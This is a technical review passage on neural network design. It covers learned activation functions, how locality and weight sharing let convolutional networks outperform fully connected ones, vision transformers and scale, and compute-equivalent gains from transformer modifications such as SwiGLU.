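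Researchers are still developing KANs, mainly for scientific problems. *SW-KAN* (2026) replaces the splines with another family of polynomials, and reviews work in which KANs solved equations from solid mechanics faster and more accurately than MLPs. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) uses a network with only 20 splines. At that size, a scientist can plot every function and try to recognise a formula, a benefit that accuracy comparisons don't measure.

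### Tuning a function and then freezing it

A KAN's functions are learned as part of one network, so one cannot tell from them whether a learned shape is useful in itself. Teney and colleagues worked in two stages to separate the shape's usefulness from the network it was learned in, in the 2026 transformer study that found faster learning on arithmetic.

In the first stage, they replaced the GELU functions in a small GPT-2-style transformer with a linear spline, which is made of straight lines between evenly spaced points whose heights are learned. For text they used 122 points between −20 and 20. Such a spline can imitate a wave or a sharp step as easily as a straight line. They trained the weights on most of the training data and the spline only on the part they had set aside, for example 20%.

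If the spline and the network's weights learned from the same examples, the spline could adapt to that particular set of weights and help the network memorise the examples. The spline would then be of little use in a new network. With separate data, a change to the spline counts as an improvement only if it helps on examples that the weights have not learned from.

For the same reason, they trained several models at once. The models started from different random weights but shared one spline, so the spline had to suit all of them. On *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories, a two-layer transformer with GELU predicted 63.7% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. A spline tuned on one model raised this to 63.8%, and one tuned on six models raised it to 64.3%.

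In the second stage, they froze the spline and trained new networks from scratch in the standard way. The spline could no longer adapt, so any remaining improvement came from its shape.

### Large gains on narrow tasks

The algorithmic tasks included four-digit addition, checking brackets, copying a sequence and nested arithmetic modulo 7, such as (2 − (6 − 1)) · 3. On addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned transformer trained two to three times as fast as the standard one, even though Teney and colleagues had already set the standard transformer's learning rate as high as stable training allowed. On some tasks, the standard network's accuracy and speed varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the learned functions removed most of this variation. They also improved generalisation on nested arithmetic, where the standard transformer fitted all its training examples but made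 mistakes on new ones, and the tuned one closed this gap.

The copying task tested whether a network could handle longer sequences than it had seen. The weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, the spline was tuned on sequences of up to 15, and the test used sequences of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths it had not seen. Encoding positions differently helped somewhat, and tuning the activation functions helped further, but the problem was not solved. The choice of held-out data used for tuning can therefore influence what the function learns, which in this case was a tendency to work on longer sequences.

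The few gains that carried over were mostly between similar tasks, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Between less similar tasks, an activation function that helped on one often hurt performance on the other, even though all the tasks were simple exercises with numbers or symbols.

### Small gains on text and code

The gains were much smaller on stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia articles and program code, but the functions transferred well from one dataset to another. Most resembled a short burst of a sine wave. When Teney and colleagues made the curves more symmetrical, accuracy nearly always fell, so the small irregularities helped. Starting the search from GELU gave functions better than GELU but worse than those learned from scratch.

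Researchers also tried to learn a replacement for the exponential function in attention, but on text the learned function at best matched the standard formula. Either that formula is already close to the best of its kind or the search was too difficult, and the experiment cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

In a larger test, they learned an activation function in a two-layer network and used it in deeper networks with up to 162 million parameters. The data was *FineWeb*, a large collection of English web pages. The table gives the loss on new text, averaged over three runs.

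| Layers | No activation function in the MLP | ReLU | GELU | Learned spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

With 12 layers, adding ReLU lowers the loss by 0.17. Replacing ReLU with the learned spline lowers it by another 0.04, so adding a nonlinearity helps about four times as much as tuning its shape.

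Training the 12-layer network took almost three times as long with the exact spline. A degree-18 polynomial imitated the spline closely and took only about 4% longer than ReLU. The 1993 theorem does not rule out this activation function, because the function follows the polynomial only within a fixed interval. Teney and colleagues also tried to learn the polynomial's coefficients directly, without a spline, but gradient descent failed completely, even though polynomials can represent curves similar to those it found with splines.

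Teney and colleagues point out that their models are tiny compared with leading language models and that the differences may vanish with more data. On the smaller text datasets, the advantage was largest early in training and then shrank. Their search also excluded some possible designs, including gated layers, in which one signal multiplies another, and more complicated forms of attention.

### Functions proposed by AlphaEvolve

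A search can also cover computer programs instead of curves. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write new programs based on the best ones so far. The search began with ReLU. For each proposed activation function, the system trained small MLPs on simple functions, such as polynomials, waves and physics formulas, and tested them outside the range of the training inputs. A network might be trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and tested on inputs from 0.5 to 1. A cap on arithmetic operations limited how much compute each proposal needed.

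The search first rediscovered known functions such as GELU, then combined them with waves. One result was

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx)).

Later proposals used averages over the whole batch of examples instead of treating each number separately. They did extremely well in the search but were overfitted to the test problems.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues then trained standard networks with the new functions on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CLRS-30 and a molecule task. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that imitates classical algorithms still works on larger inputs, and the molecule task tests predictions for unfamiliar chemical structures. Higher scores are better, except for the error in the search, where lower is better.

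| Activation function | Error in the search (× 1,000) | CIFAR-10 | CLRS-30 | Molecules | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7 | 86.2 | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| GELU + 0.1·sin x | 54.7 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| "Turbulent" (uses the batch) | 29.8 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 61.0 |

The function with by far the lowest error in this table's search column was the worst on all four new tasks. The search overfit even though it tested functions outside the training range, because it could adapt to the test problems over many rounds. GELU-Sinc did best on algorithms and molecules, the two tasks that require generalising to a different kind of input, but it beat GELU there by less than two points and was slightly worse on ImageNet. GELU alone accounts for about half of the improvement over ReLU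 on algorithms, so the search added only modestly to what designers had found by hand.

### How general a learned function can be

A learned function does not have to be narrow. Arun Prakash A (2026), in *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures*, trained a small transformer to recognise ImageNet photographs and learned a single function along with the weights. The function had only five adjustable numbers and ended close to

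0.22 + 0.12·cos z − 0.42·cos 2z + 0.83·sin z − 0.59·sin 2z.

Five training runs produced nearly the same coefficients for the learned activation function. The function is bounded, continuous and not constant, so Hornik's 1991 theorem applies to it. A new network with the same architecture reached 63.91% accuracy on ImageNet using the frozen function, compared with 62.45% using GELU.

Arun Prakash A then tested the same frozen function in four other architectures, one of them without attention, on four image datasets. Among 11 activation functions, it was best in 15 of the 16 combinations of architecture and dataset. When the training settings were tuned separately for each function, it was still best in 11 of the 16. A frozen approximation of GELU with the same kind of formula did not give these gains, so they came from the learned coefficients. The method used neither held-out data nor parallel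 models. With only five shared coefficients, the function perhaps had little room to adapt to one set of weights.

However, Arun Prakash A cites an earlier experiment in which networks with a frozen copy of a learned activation function did no better than ReLU networks. The new tests also covered only image classification, and the networks had about 100,000 parameters except in the ImageNet tests.

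Together with the results on text, this suggests that a learned activation function transfers when the new data resembles the data it was learned from. The large gains came from narrow tasks, where a function can encode a specific pattern, such as the repetition in modular arithmetic. That pattern is useless or harmful elsewhere. Photographs and text have less of this regularity, and on them learned functions can improve little on GELU.

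It is still unclear how much generality a learned function has to give up. In the 2025 experiments, the function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together beat ReLU by a wide margin on average, so one shape can serve several related tasks. Teney and colleagues suggest tuning a transformer's functions on many tasks at once, which would test whether the same function can help with both arithmetic and language.

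## Image recognition with fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks

On photographs, the pattern of connections can matter far more than the activation function. For example, all the networks in the random-label study used ReLU, but the convolutional ones did much better than the MLPs on the true labels.

### Locality and weight sharing

Suppose a layer takes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and produces 64 numbers at each position. A fully connected layer links each of the 3,072 inputs to each of the 65,536 outputs, which requires 201,326,592 weights. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters produces an output of the same size with 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights.

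Two restrictions account for the difference. Locality means that each output depends only on the 3 × 3 pixels around its position, so each output has 27 weights instead of 3,072, and the layer has about 1.8 million. Weight sharing means that all 1,024 positions use the same 64 filters, which divides the number of weights by 1,024. A network with locality but without weight sharing is called a locally connected network.

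The restrictions don't let a network represent anything new. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write the convolution of a 2 × 3 image with a 2 × 2 filter as multiplication by the matrix

( f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ 0 )
( 0 f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ ).

A fully connected layer has 12 free weights in this matrix, and training could in principle set four of them to zero and make the other eight equal in pairs. Any advantage of convolution must therefore come from training, generalisation or the computing resources required.

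An MLP starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, an MLP learns just as well, but a convolutional network does much worse.

### Why a fully connected network needs more examples

A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so a proof that the fully connected network needs more examples has to take the training algorithm into account. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives such a proof, based on a symmetry of gradient descent.

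A unit in the first layer receives an image x only through the weighted sum w · x, which doesn't change when w and x are rotated together. Here x is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, so rotating it mixes pixel values, for instance by replacing x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, rather than turning the picture on its side. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training images to w, so rotating all the images rotates the steps too. Initial weights drawn from a normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction. A fully connected network therefore learns a rotated task exactly as well as the original, so it can learn the original only if it can learn every rotated version. The same holds for reflections, such as flipping the sign of one pixel.

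Li and colleagues illustrate why fully connected networks need more examples than convolutional ones, using images in which a single pixel is 1 or −1 and all others are 0. The label is the sign of that pixel. Suppose a fully connected network is trained on 400 such images of 1,000 pixels each. In at least 60% of new images, the nonzero pixel is one that was 0 in every training example. Flipping the sign of that pixel in all images leaves the training examples unchanged but turns the new image into its opposite. By symmetry, the network is equally likely to give either image the label 1, so it is right only half the time on these images, and its overall error is at least 30%. A convolutional network that applies one weight to every pixel and adds up the results can learn the task from a single example.

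The main theorem concerns inputs of 2d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The label states whether the sum of the squares of the first d numbers is larger than that of the last d. At least one convolutional network can learn this task from a fixed number of examples, whatever the value of d, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows at least as fast as d². The rotated versions of the task include one for every rotation in d dimensions, and such a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 499,500 for d = 1,000. The inputs have the same distribution in every version, so the right version can be identified only from the labels, each of which provides at most one bit of information.

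In a related result, the target is a sum of d squares with unknown coefficients, and each training example includes the sum's exact value. For d = 100, a convolutional network can learn the target from 100 examples, while a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 to reduce its mean squared error to 10% of the target's mean square.

The theorem holds for fully connected networks of any width and depth and with any activation function, so changing the activation function cannot close the gap. It covers gradient descent with or without momentum, random batches, changing learning rates and a penalty on squared weights, provided that the first layer's initial weights come from a normal distribution. It does not cover penalties on the absolute values of weights, or Adam and AdaGrad, two popular optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. These methods depend on the pixel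 axes, so they lack full rotation symmetry, but shuffling the pixels still makes no difference to them. For such methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap, with the number of examples growing in proportion to d instead of d², on the task of telling whether two white pixels on a black line are adjacent or have one pixel between them.

### Images with a movable signal

Comparing two sums of squares is unlike recognising a cat, which may appear anywhere in a picture. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) therefore studied images made of k patches with d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and noise covers the whole image. The label is the sign of the pattern. All their networks use the same activation function, which sets small signals to zero.

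Apart from constants, logarithms and the noise level, they proved that

- a convolutional network needs at most k + d examples;
- a locally connected network needs at least kd and at most k(k + d);
- a fully connected network needs at least k²d.

For 100 patches of 25 numbers, these formulas give 125 for the convolutional network, between 2,500 and 12,500 for the locally connected one, and 250,000 for the fully connected one. The fully connected network has to learn which pixels form a patch and then learn the pattern separately in each patch, and each of these adds a factor of k. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second. However, the convolutional network in the proof has the exact patch borders built in, which no network has for real photographs.

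Locality can also reduce the optimisation error. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) shows that when labels depend on a few neighbouring bits in a long string, gradient descent can learn the task efficiently with a convolutional network but has difficulty with a fully connected network of polynomial size. As in the parity problem, the fully connected network's gradient carries too little information about which bits matter. The convolutional network's filters cover only neighbouring bits, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search.

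### Locality and weight sharing in experiments

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured the effects of the two restrictions, locality and weight sharing, separately on CIFAR-10. He started from a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. He then removed weight sharing, and then locality too. All versions used ReLU. The table gives the test accuracy after 4,000 passes through the data.

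| Connections | Deep: parameters | Deep: accuracy | Shallow: parameters | Shallow: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.79% | 138 million | 87.05% |
| Locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.07% | 147 million | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 63.62% | 256 million | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and also removing locality lowered it by another 7 to 22. Weight sharing mattered less than one might expect from the theorem on movable patterns. One possible reason is that Neyshabur used data augmentation throughout, training on randomly altered copies of the images. If an object appears in a new place in one of these copies, the filters there can learn to recognise it too.

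### Fully connected networks that acquire the bias

The d² gap depends on the initial weights, optimiser and penalty favouring no direction in the space of images. Two experiments changed one of these conditions and made fully connected networks much better at recognising photographs.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, changed the initial weights. They trained a convolutional network with three layers on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, and it reached about 72%. A fully connected network of the corresponding size reached at most 57.5%. They also copied the convolutional network's weights into the fully connected network at various stages of training, filling the remaining places with zeros. The copy computed the same function as the original, but further training could now change every weight independently.

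Even a fully connected copy of the untrained convolutional network reached 62.5%. A copy made after about 20 passes through the data ended up slightly better than the fully trained convolutional network. The copies also stayed close to a convolutional form, with weights outside the original local filters never making up more than 8% of the total weight size, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. Fully connected networks can therefore represent good solutions, and gradient descent improves these solutions when it starts nearby, but it ends up elsewhere when it starts from ordinary random weights. In experiments by Bencomo and colleagues, meta-learned initial weights similarly removed most of the differences between architectures.

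Neyshabur changed the penalty instead. His method, β-LASSO, moves every weight a little towards zero at each step, then sets weights with magnitudes below a threshold to exactly zero. The threshold is β times the penalty strength, or 0.0005 when β = 50 and the penalty strength is 0.00001. The method raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy from 78.63% to 85.19%, close to the 85.86% of its locally connected version.

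The surviving connections of each first-layer unit were concentrated in a small area of the image. The method does not favour nearby pixels and would work equally well if the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way, so the network learned from the data which pixels belong together. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty that draws weights towards one another. With this penalty, a fully connected network also learned similar filters at different positions.

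These methods reduce the estimation error but not the memory or computation the networks need. Neyshabur's software stored and multiplied all the zeros, so the network used as much of both as before. The fully connected copies that d'Ascoli and colleagues made of convolutional networks can take up several orders of magnitude more memory than the originals.

### Vision transformers and the size of the dataset

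More data can also make up for a missing bias. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues tested this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) with the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and treats them like the words of a sentence. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of this size. Attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on, and before training, the position codes contain no information about which patches are next to each other.

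The design still builds in some assumptions about images. Cutting the image into patches keeps neighbouring pixels together, and every patch passes through the same small MLP. But the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViTs on three datasets of labelled images and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on ImageNet. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy for two sizes of network.

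| Images in pre-training | ViT-Base, 86 million parameters | ViT-Large, 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, and convolutional networks did better than both. When trained on 303 million, the larger ViT did clearly better than the smaller one and was competitive with the best convolutional networks. In experiments on subsets of JFT-300M with the same training settings, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs similar compute, on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more.

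ViTs trained on large datasets learned similar position embeddings for nearby patches, and some attention heads in their early layers attended only to patches close by. The ViTs had thus learned part of what is built into a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". They also found that ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. One ViT reached 87.12% on ImageNet with less than half the compute of a ResNet that reached 87.22%.

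### Scaling up MLPs

If data can replace inductive bias, it should also help networks with even less bias than a ViT. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with MLPs that receive the whole image as one list of numbers. Their best design used residual connections and layer normalisation, and had up to 124 million parameters.

Without extra data, an MLP trained for 5,000 passes with data augmentation reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, while a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 93.2% and 69.7%. Pre-training on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k raised the best MLP to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, but only to 43.3% on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 crops of each test image raised these figures to 95.5% and 51.5%. The large gain from cropping on ImageNet suggests that MLPs are less accurate on objects that are not in the centre. The MLPs also received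 images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas the ResNet received them at their original size, so the missing inductive bias may not explain the whole gap.

On CIFAR-10, the MLP was slightly more accurate than the ResNet, but it had seen about 240 times as many images. More images did not make up for the lack of data augmentation. Without augmentation, an MLP pre-trained on 12 million images reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while an MLP trained with augmentation on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 75.4%. Augmentation builds in the human knowledge that a shifted or mirrored cat is still a cat, so it supplies some inductive bias through the data. The MLPs also learned more local features with it.

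The MLPs' results improved predictably with scale, and the best use of extra compute was to increase data more than model size. Under the fitted formulas, the best use of 100 times as much compute is to train on about 20 times as many examples with about 5 times as many parameters. For language-model transformers, the estimate from an earlier study was about tenfold for both. Bachmann and colleagues interpret the MLPs' greater need for data as a result of the networks' weak inductive bias.

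### Convolutional networks with the same compute

The ViT outperformed convolutional networks in 2020 partly because those networks used old designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined many known improvements in a purely convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which was competitive with the leading vision transformers of the time.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, made the comparison with far more data. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion labelled images. They compared the results with published results for ViTs trained on 3 billion images, and estimated how long those ViTs would take to train on the same type of processor.

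| Network | Type | Pre-training, in processor core hours | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Additional augmentation in fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs outperform convolutional networks in a fair comparison. However, the datasets were not identical, and NFNets were designed for this type of processor and run less efficiently on others. Many ImageNet photographs also show several objects but have only one label, so accuracies near 90% may hide real differences between networks.

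The built-in locality and weight sharing did no visible harm with 4 billion images. This weakens the idea that a strong bias hurts performance when data is plentiful. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had suggested that learning patterns directly from a large dataset could be better than building them in.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use both architectures, often together. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) is a ViT with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Its developers then trained smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts to imitate it, a method called distillation, to suit different compute budgets. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), the ConvNeXts have 29 to 198 million parameters and are meant for devices with little computing power.

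A ViT and a ConvNeXt distilled from the same teacher model can perform almost equally well. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares two such models on several chest X-ray datasets. With 512 × 512 pixel images, their scores differed by at most one point on each dataset, and the ConvNeXt usually scored higher.

Convolutional networks still do better with less data. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares a convolutional network of 95 million parameters with a ViT of 97 million in a system that finds objects in aerial images. On the DOTA dataset, the convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a standard measure of detection. The gap was narrower on the larger xView dataset. *X-Distill* (2026) attributes the continued use of convolutional networks in medical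 diagnosis and factory inspection to the shortage of large labelled datasets in those fields.

Researchers are still looking for ways to give small ViTs a spatial bias. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes ViTs as fragile when either the network or the dataset is small. One remedy is distillation from a convolutional teacher, which *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces to DeiT, a data-efficient successor of the first ViT. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) applies a similar method to a ViT trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, a small dataset. After training, the ViT's attention covered the image much like that of a ViT pre-trained on all of ImageNet.

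### Whether scale replaces inductive bias

The disagreement about scale extends beyond image recognition. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts two views. Richard Sutton thinks that general methods with more computation have consistently beaten built-in knowledge, while Goyal and Bengio think that reliable generalisation to unfamiliar data needs biases that scale alone does not supply.

The image experiments support Sutton's view for accuracy on familiar kinds of images, at least in the comparison between ViTs and convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues go further and conclude that compute and data are the most important factors for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent enough functions and has stable gradients. The large MLPs appear to meet that definition but were far behind on ImageNet. No one has tested whether billions of images would close the gap,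 so the conclusion is well supported only for architectures that have some bias towards images.

An architecture with a weaker inductive bias may need more compute even if it eventually reaches the same accuracy. Suppose a network's error falls as a · C^(−0.25), where C is the compute. An architecture that halves a then reaches any given error with one-sixteenth of the compute. Its advantage would disappear only if the other architecture's error fell faster as compute grew, or if both reached an error that neither could reduce further.

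The exponent can also depend on the architecture, in which case the gap changes with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found this in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, which studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Architectures with this symmetry built in improved faster with more parameters, data and compute, so their advantage grew with scale. The rotation symmetry is exact, whereas photographs fit the assumptions behind convolution only approximately, since photographers tend to put the main object in the centre. Scale may therefore make up for the lack of a built-in bias more easily when that bias is only approximately right.

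## Changing the activation or the architecture of a language model

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Almost any workable design reaches a lower loss with more parameters, data and compute, so anyone comparing two designs has to state what is held fixed. One option is to fix the loss and compare the compute each design needs to reach it.

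### Compute saved at equal loss

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared designs by their compute-equivalent gain. If one training method reaches a certain loss with compute C and another reaches it with C/f, the second has a gain of f over the first. A gain of 2 means the second method needs half the compute. The methods may differ in architecture, activation function, optimiser or anything else except compute. Because f can change with C, Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number.

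Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a 2024 estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from hundreds of published models, which differ in many ways. They trained their own models and changed one component at a time, starting from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of only 0.5%.

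| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position codes | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Layer normalisation to a simpler version (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |

The figure for SwiGLU already accounts for its extra parameters. The saving is real, but smaller than those from the choice of optimiser or from where the normalisation is placed.

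Multiplying such gains overstates their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer resembling those of 2017, with GELU and the older normalisation, position codes and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted gain of 3.55 for the modern version over this one. The measured gain was 1.33, based on curves fitted to many model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7, still below the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The 1.17 for SwiGLU therefore applies to one particular network and could differ in another.

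### A gap that grows with compute

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer had a much larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes on the same collection of web text and fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α),

where L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. What remains, L − 1.9, is the excess loss.

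| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Solving for the compute gives C = (A / excess loss)^(1/α). Take an excess loss of 3.4, which is the loss of 5.3 from the earlier experiments:

- The modern transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.25 × 10^15 operations.
- The LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15, which is 6.8 times as many.

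For an excess loss of 2.5, the same calculation gives 3.4 × 10^16 and 8.4 × 10^17 operations, a ratio of about 25. Gundlach and colleagues report ratios of 7.9 and 29, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients.

According to these fits, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, because the transformer's exponent is larger. The two transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the four changes between them save about the same share of compute at every size tested. Gundlach and colleagues did not separately measure how SwiGLU's gain changes with scale, but they infer that none of the four changes affects the exponent much by itself.

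They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, the step from LSTM to transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, and all the changes they considered together account for a 3,360-fold gain. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, so even the gap at an excess loss of 2.5 probably lies beyond the LSTM data.

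The result also depends heavily on the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction. If the altered curve keeps its measured value at 10^16 operations, the total gain for 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. If A stays fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. It had only one layer, although a version with two layers did worse. Its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer trained on stretches of 128. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better methods for scaling LSTMs might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that the transformer needs less compute at small scale, but the size of its advantage at large scale is uncertain.

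### Multiplying two signals

SwiGLU differs from ReLU and GELU in more than the shape of a curve. Where an ordinary unit computes one weighted sum of its inputs, a SwiGLU unit computes two, g and u, and outputs

Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

The first signal acts as a gate for the second. If the second signal, u, is 3, a gate signal of 2 gives an output of about 5.3, while a gate signal of −5 gives about −0.1, so the unit is almost shut off. SwiGLU therefore changes how signals combine as well as the function applied to them.

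*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU and compared it with other gated and ungated layers. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and compute the same. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in transformers with 223 million parameters. The table gives the final loss in both studies. The training setups differed, so only figures within a column are comparable.

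| Layer inside the transformer's MLP | Shazeer | Fedus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.867 |
| SELU | not tested | 1.948 |
| Two signals multiplied, no activation function | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReLU of one signal times the other | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| GELU of one signal times the other (GEGLU) | 1.633 | 1.792 |
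| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

ReLU, GELU and Swish are almost equally good in both columns. Multiplication makes a larger difference. Even without an activation function, it provides about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in Shazeer's experiment and about 80% in the other.

The layer without an activation function computes only quadratic polynomials. A network made entirely of a fixed number of these layers would not be a universal approximator because, like a network of squaring units, it could only compute polynomials of bounded degree. In a transformer, attention and normalisation supply other nonlinearities. Still, this layer did better than ReLU, which is universal by itself, so we can't use universality to predict which layer will give the lower loss.

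The sigmoid also did better than earlier results would suggest. In Glorot and Bengio's experiments, a sigmoid network with five hidden layers barely learned to recognise shapes, but in a transformer with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, replacing ReLU with the sigmoid raised the loss by only 0.029. The sigmoid probably works better in the transformer because residual connections and normalisation help gradients pass through many layers.

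Shazeer had no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood and looks for them in optimisation. A condition number is the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate at which training removes parts of the error. This ratio was very large for the ReLU network that learned slow waves long before fast ones. If gating reduces the ratio, SwiGLU's advantage comes from faster training rather than from which functions the network can represent.

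### Changes that transfer and changes that don't

Fedus and colleagues tested dozens of modifications to the transformer, and most failed to improve it, although their inventors had reported gains. Some small changes, such as gated layers, did help. The other modifications that helped usually needed more parameters or compute, or came from the codebase used for the tests. Fedus and colleagues suspect that many published gains depend on details of the implementation. They kept the training settings the same for every modification, which may have put some designs at a disadvantage, but they argue that a useful improvement should not require special settings.

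Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer or untested variants. Their baseline, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, already used SwiGLU. They trained it three times to see how much the results varied by chance, and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Replacing SwiGLU with GEGLU changed the average by less than 0.1 percentage points. Squared ReLU, which is z² for positive z and zero otherwise, raised the average by 0.5 points. This gain is 2.4 times the standard deviation between baseline runs, which is not convincing given that they tested 19 variants.

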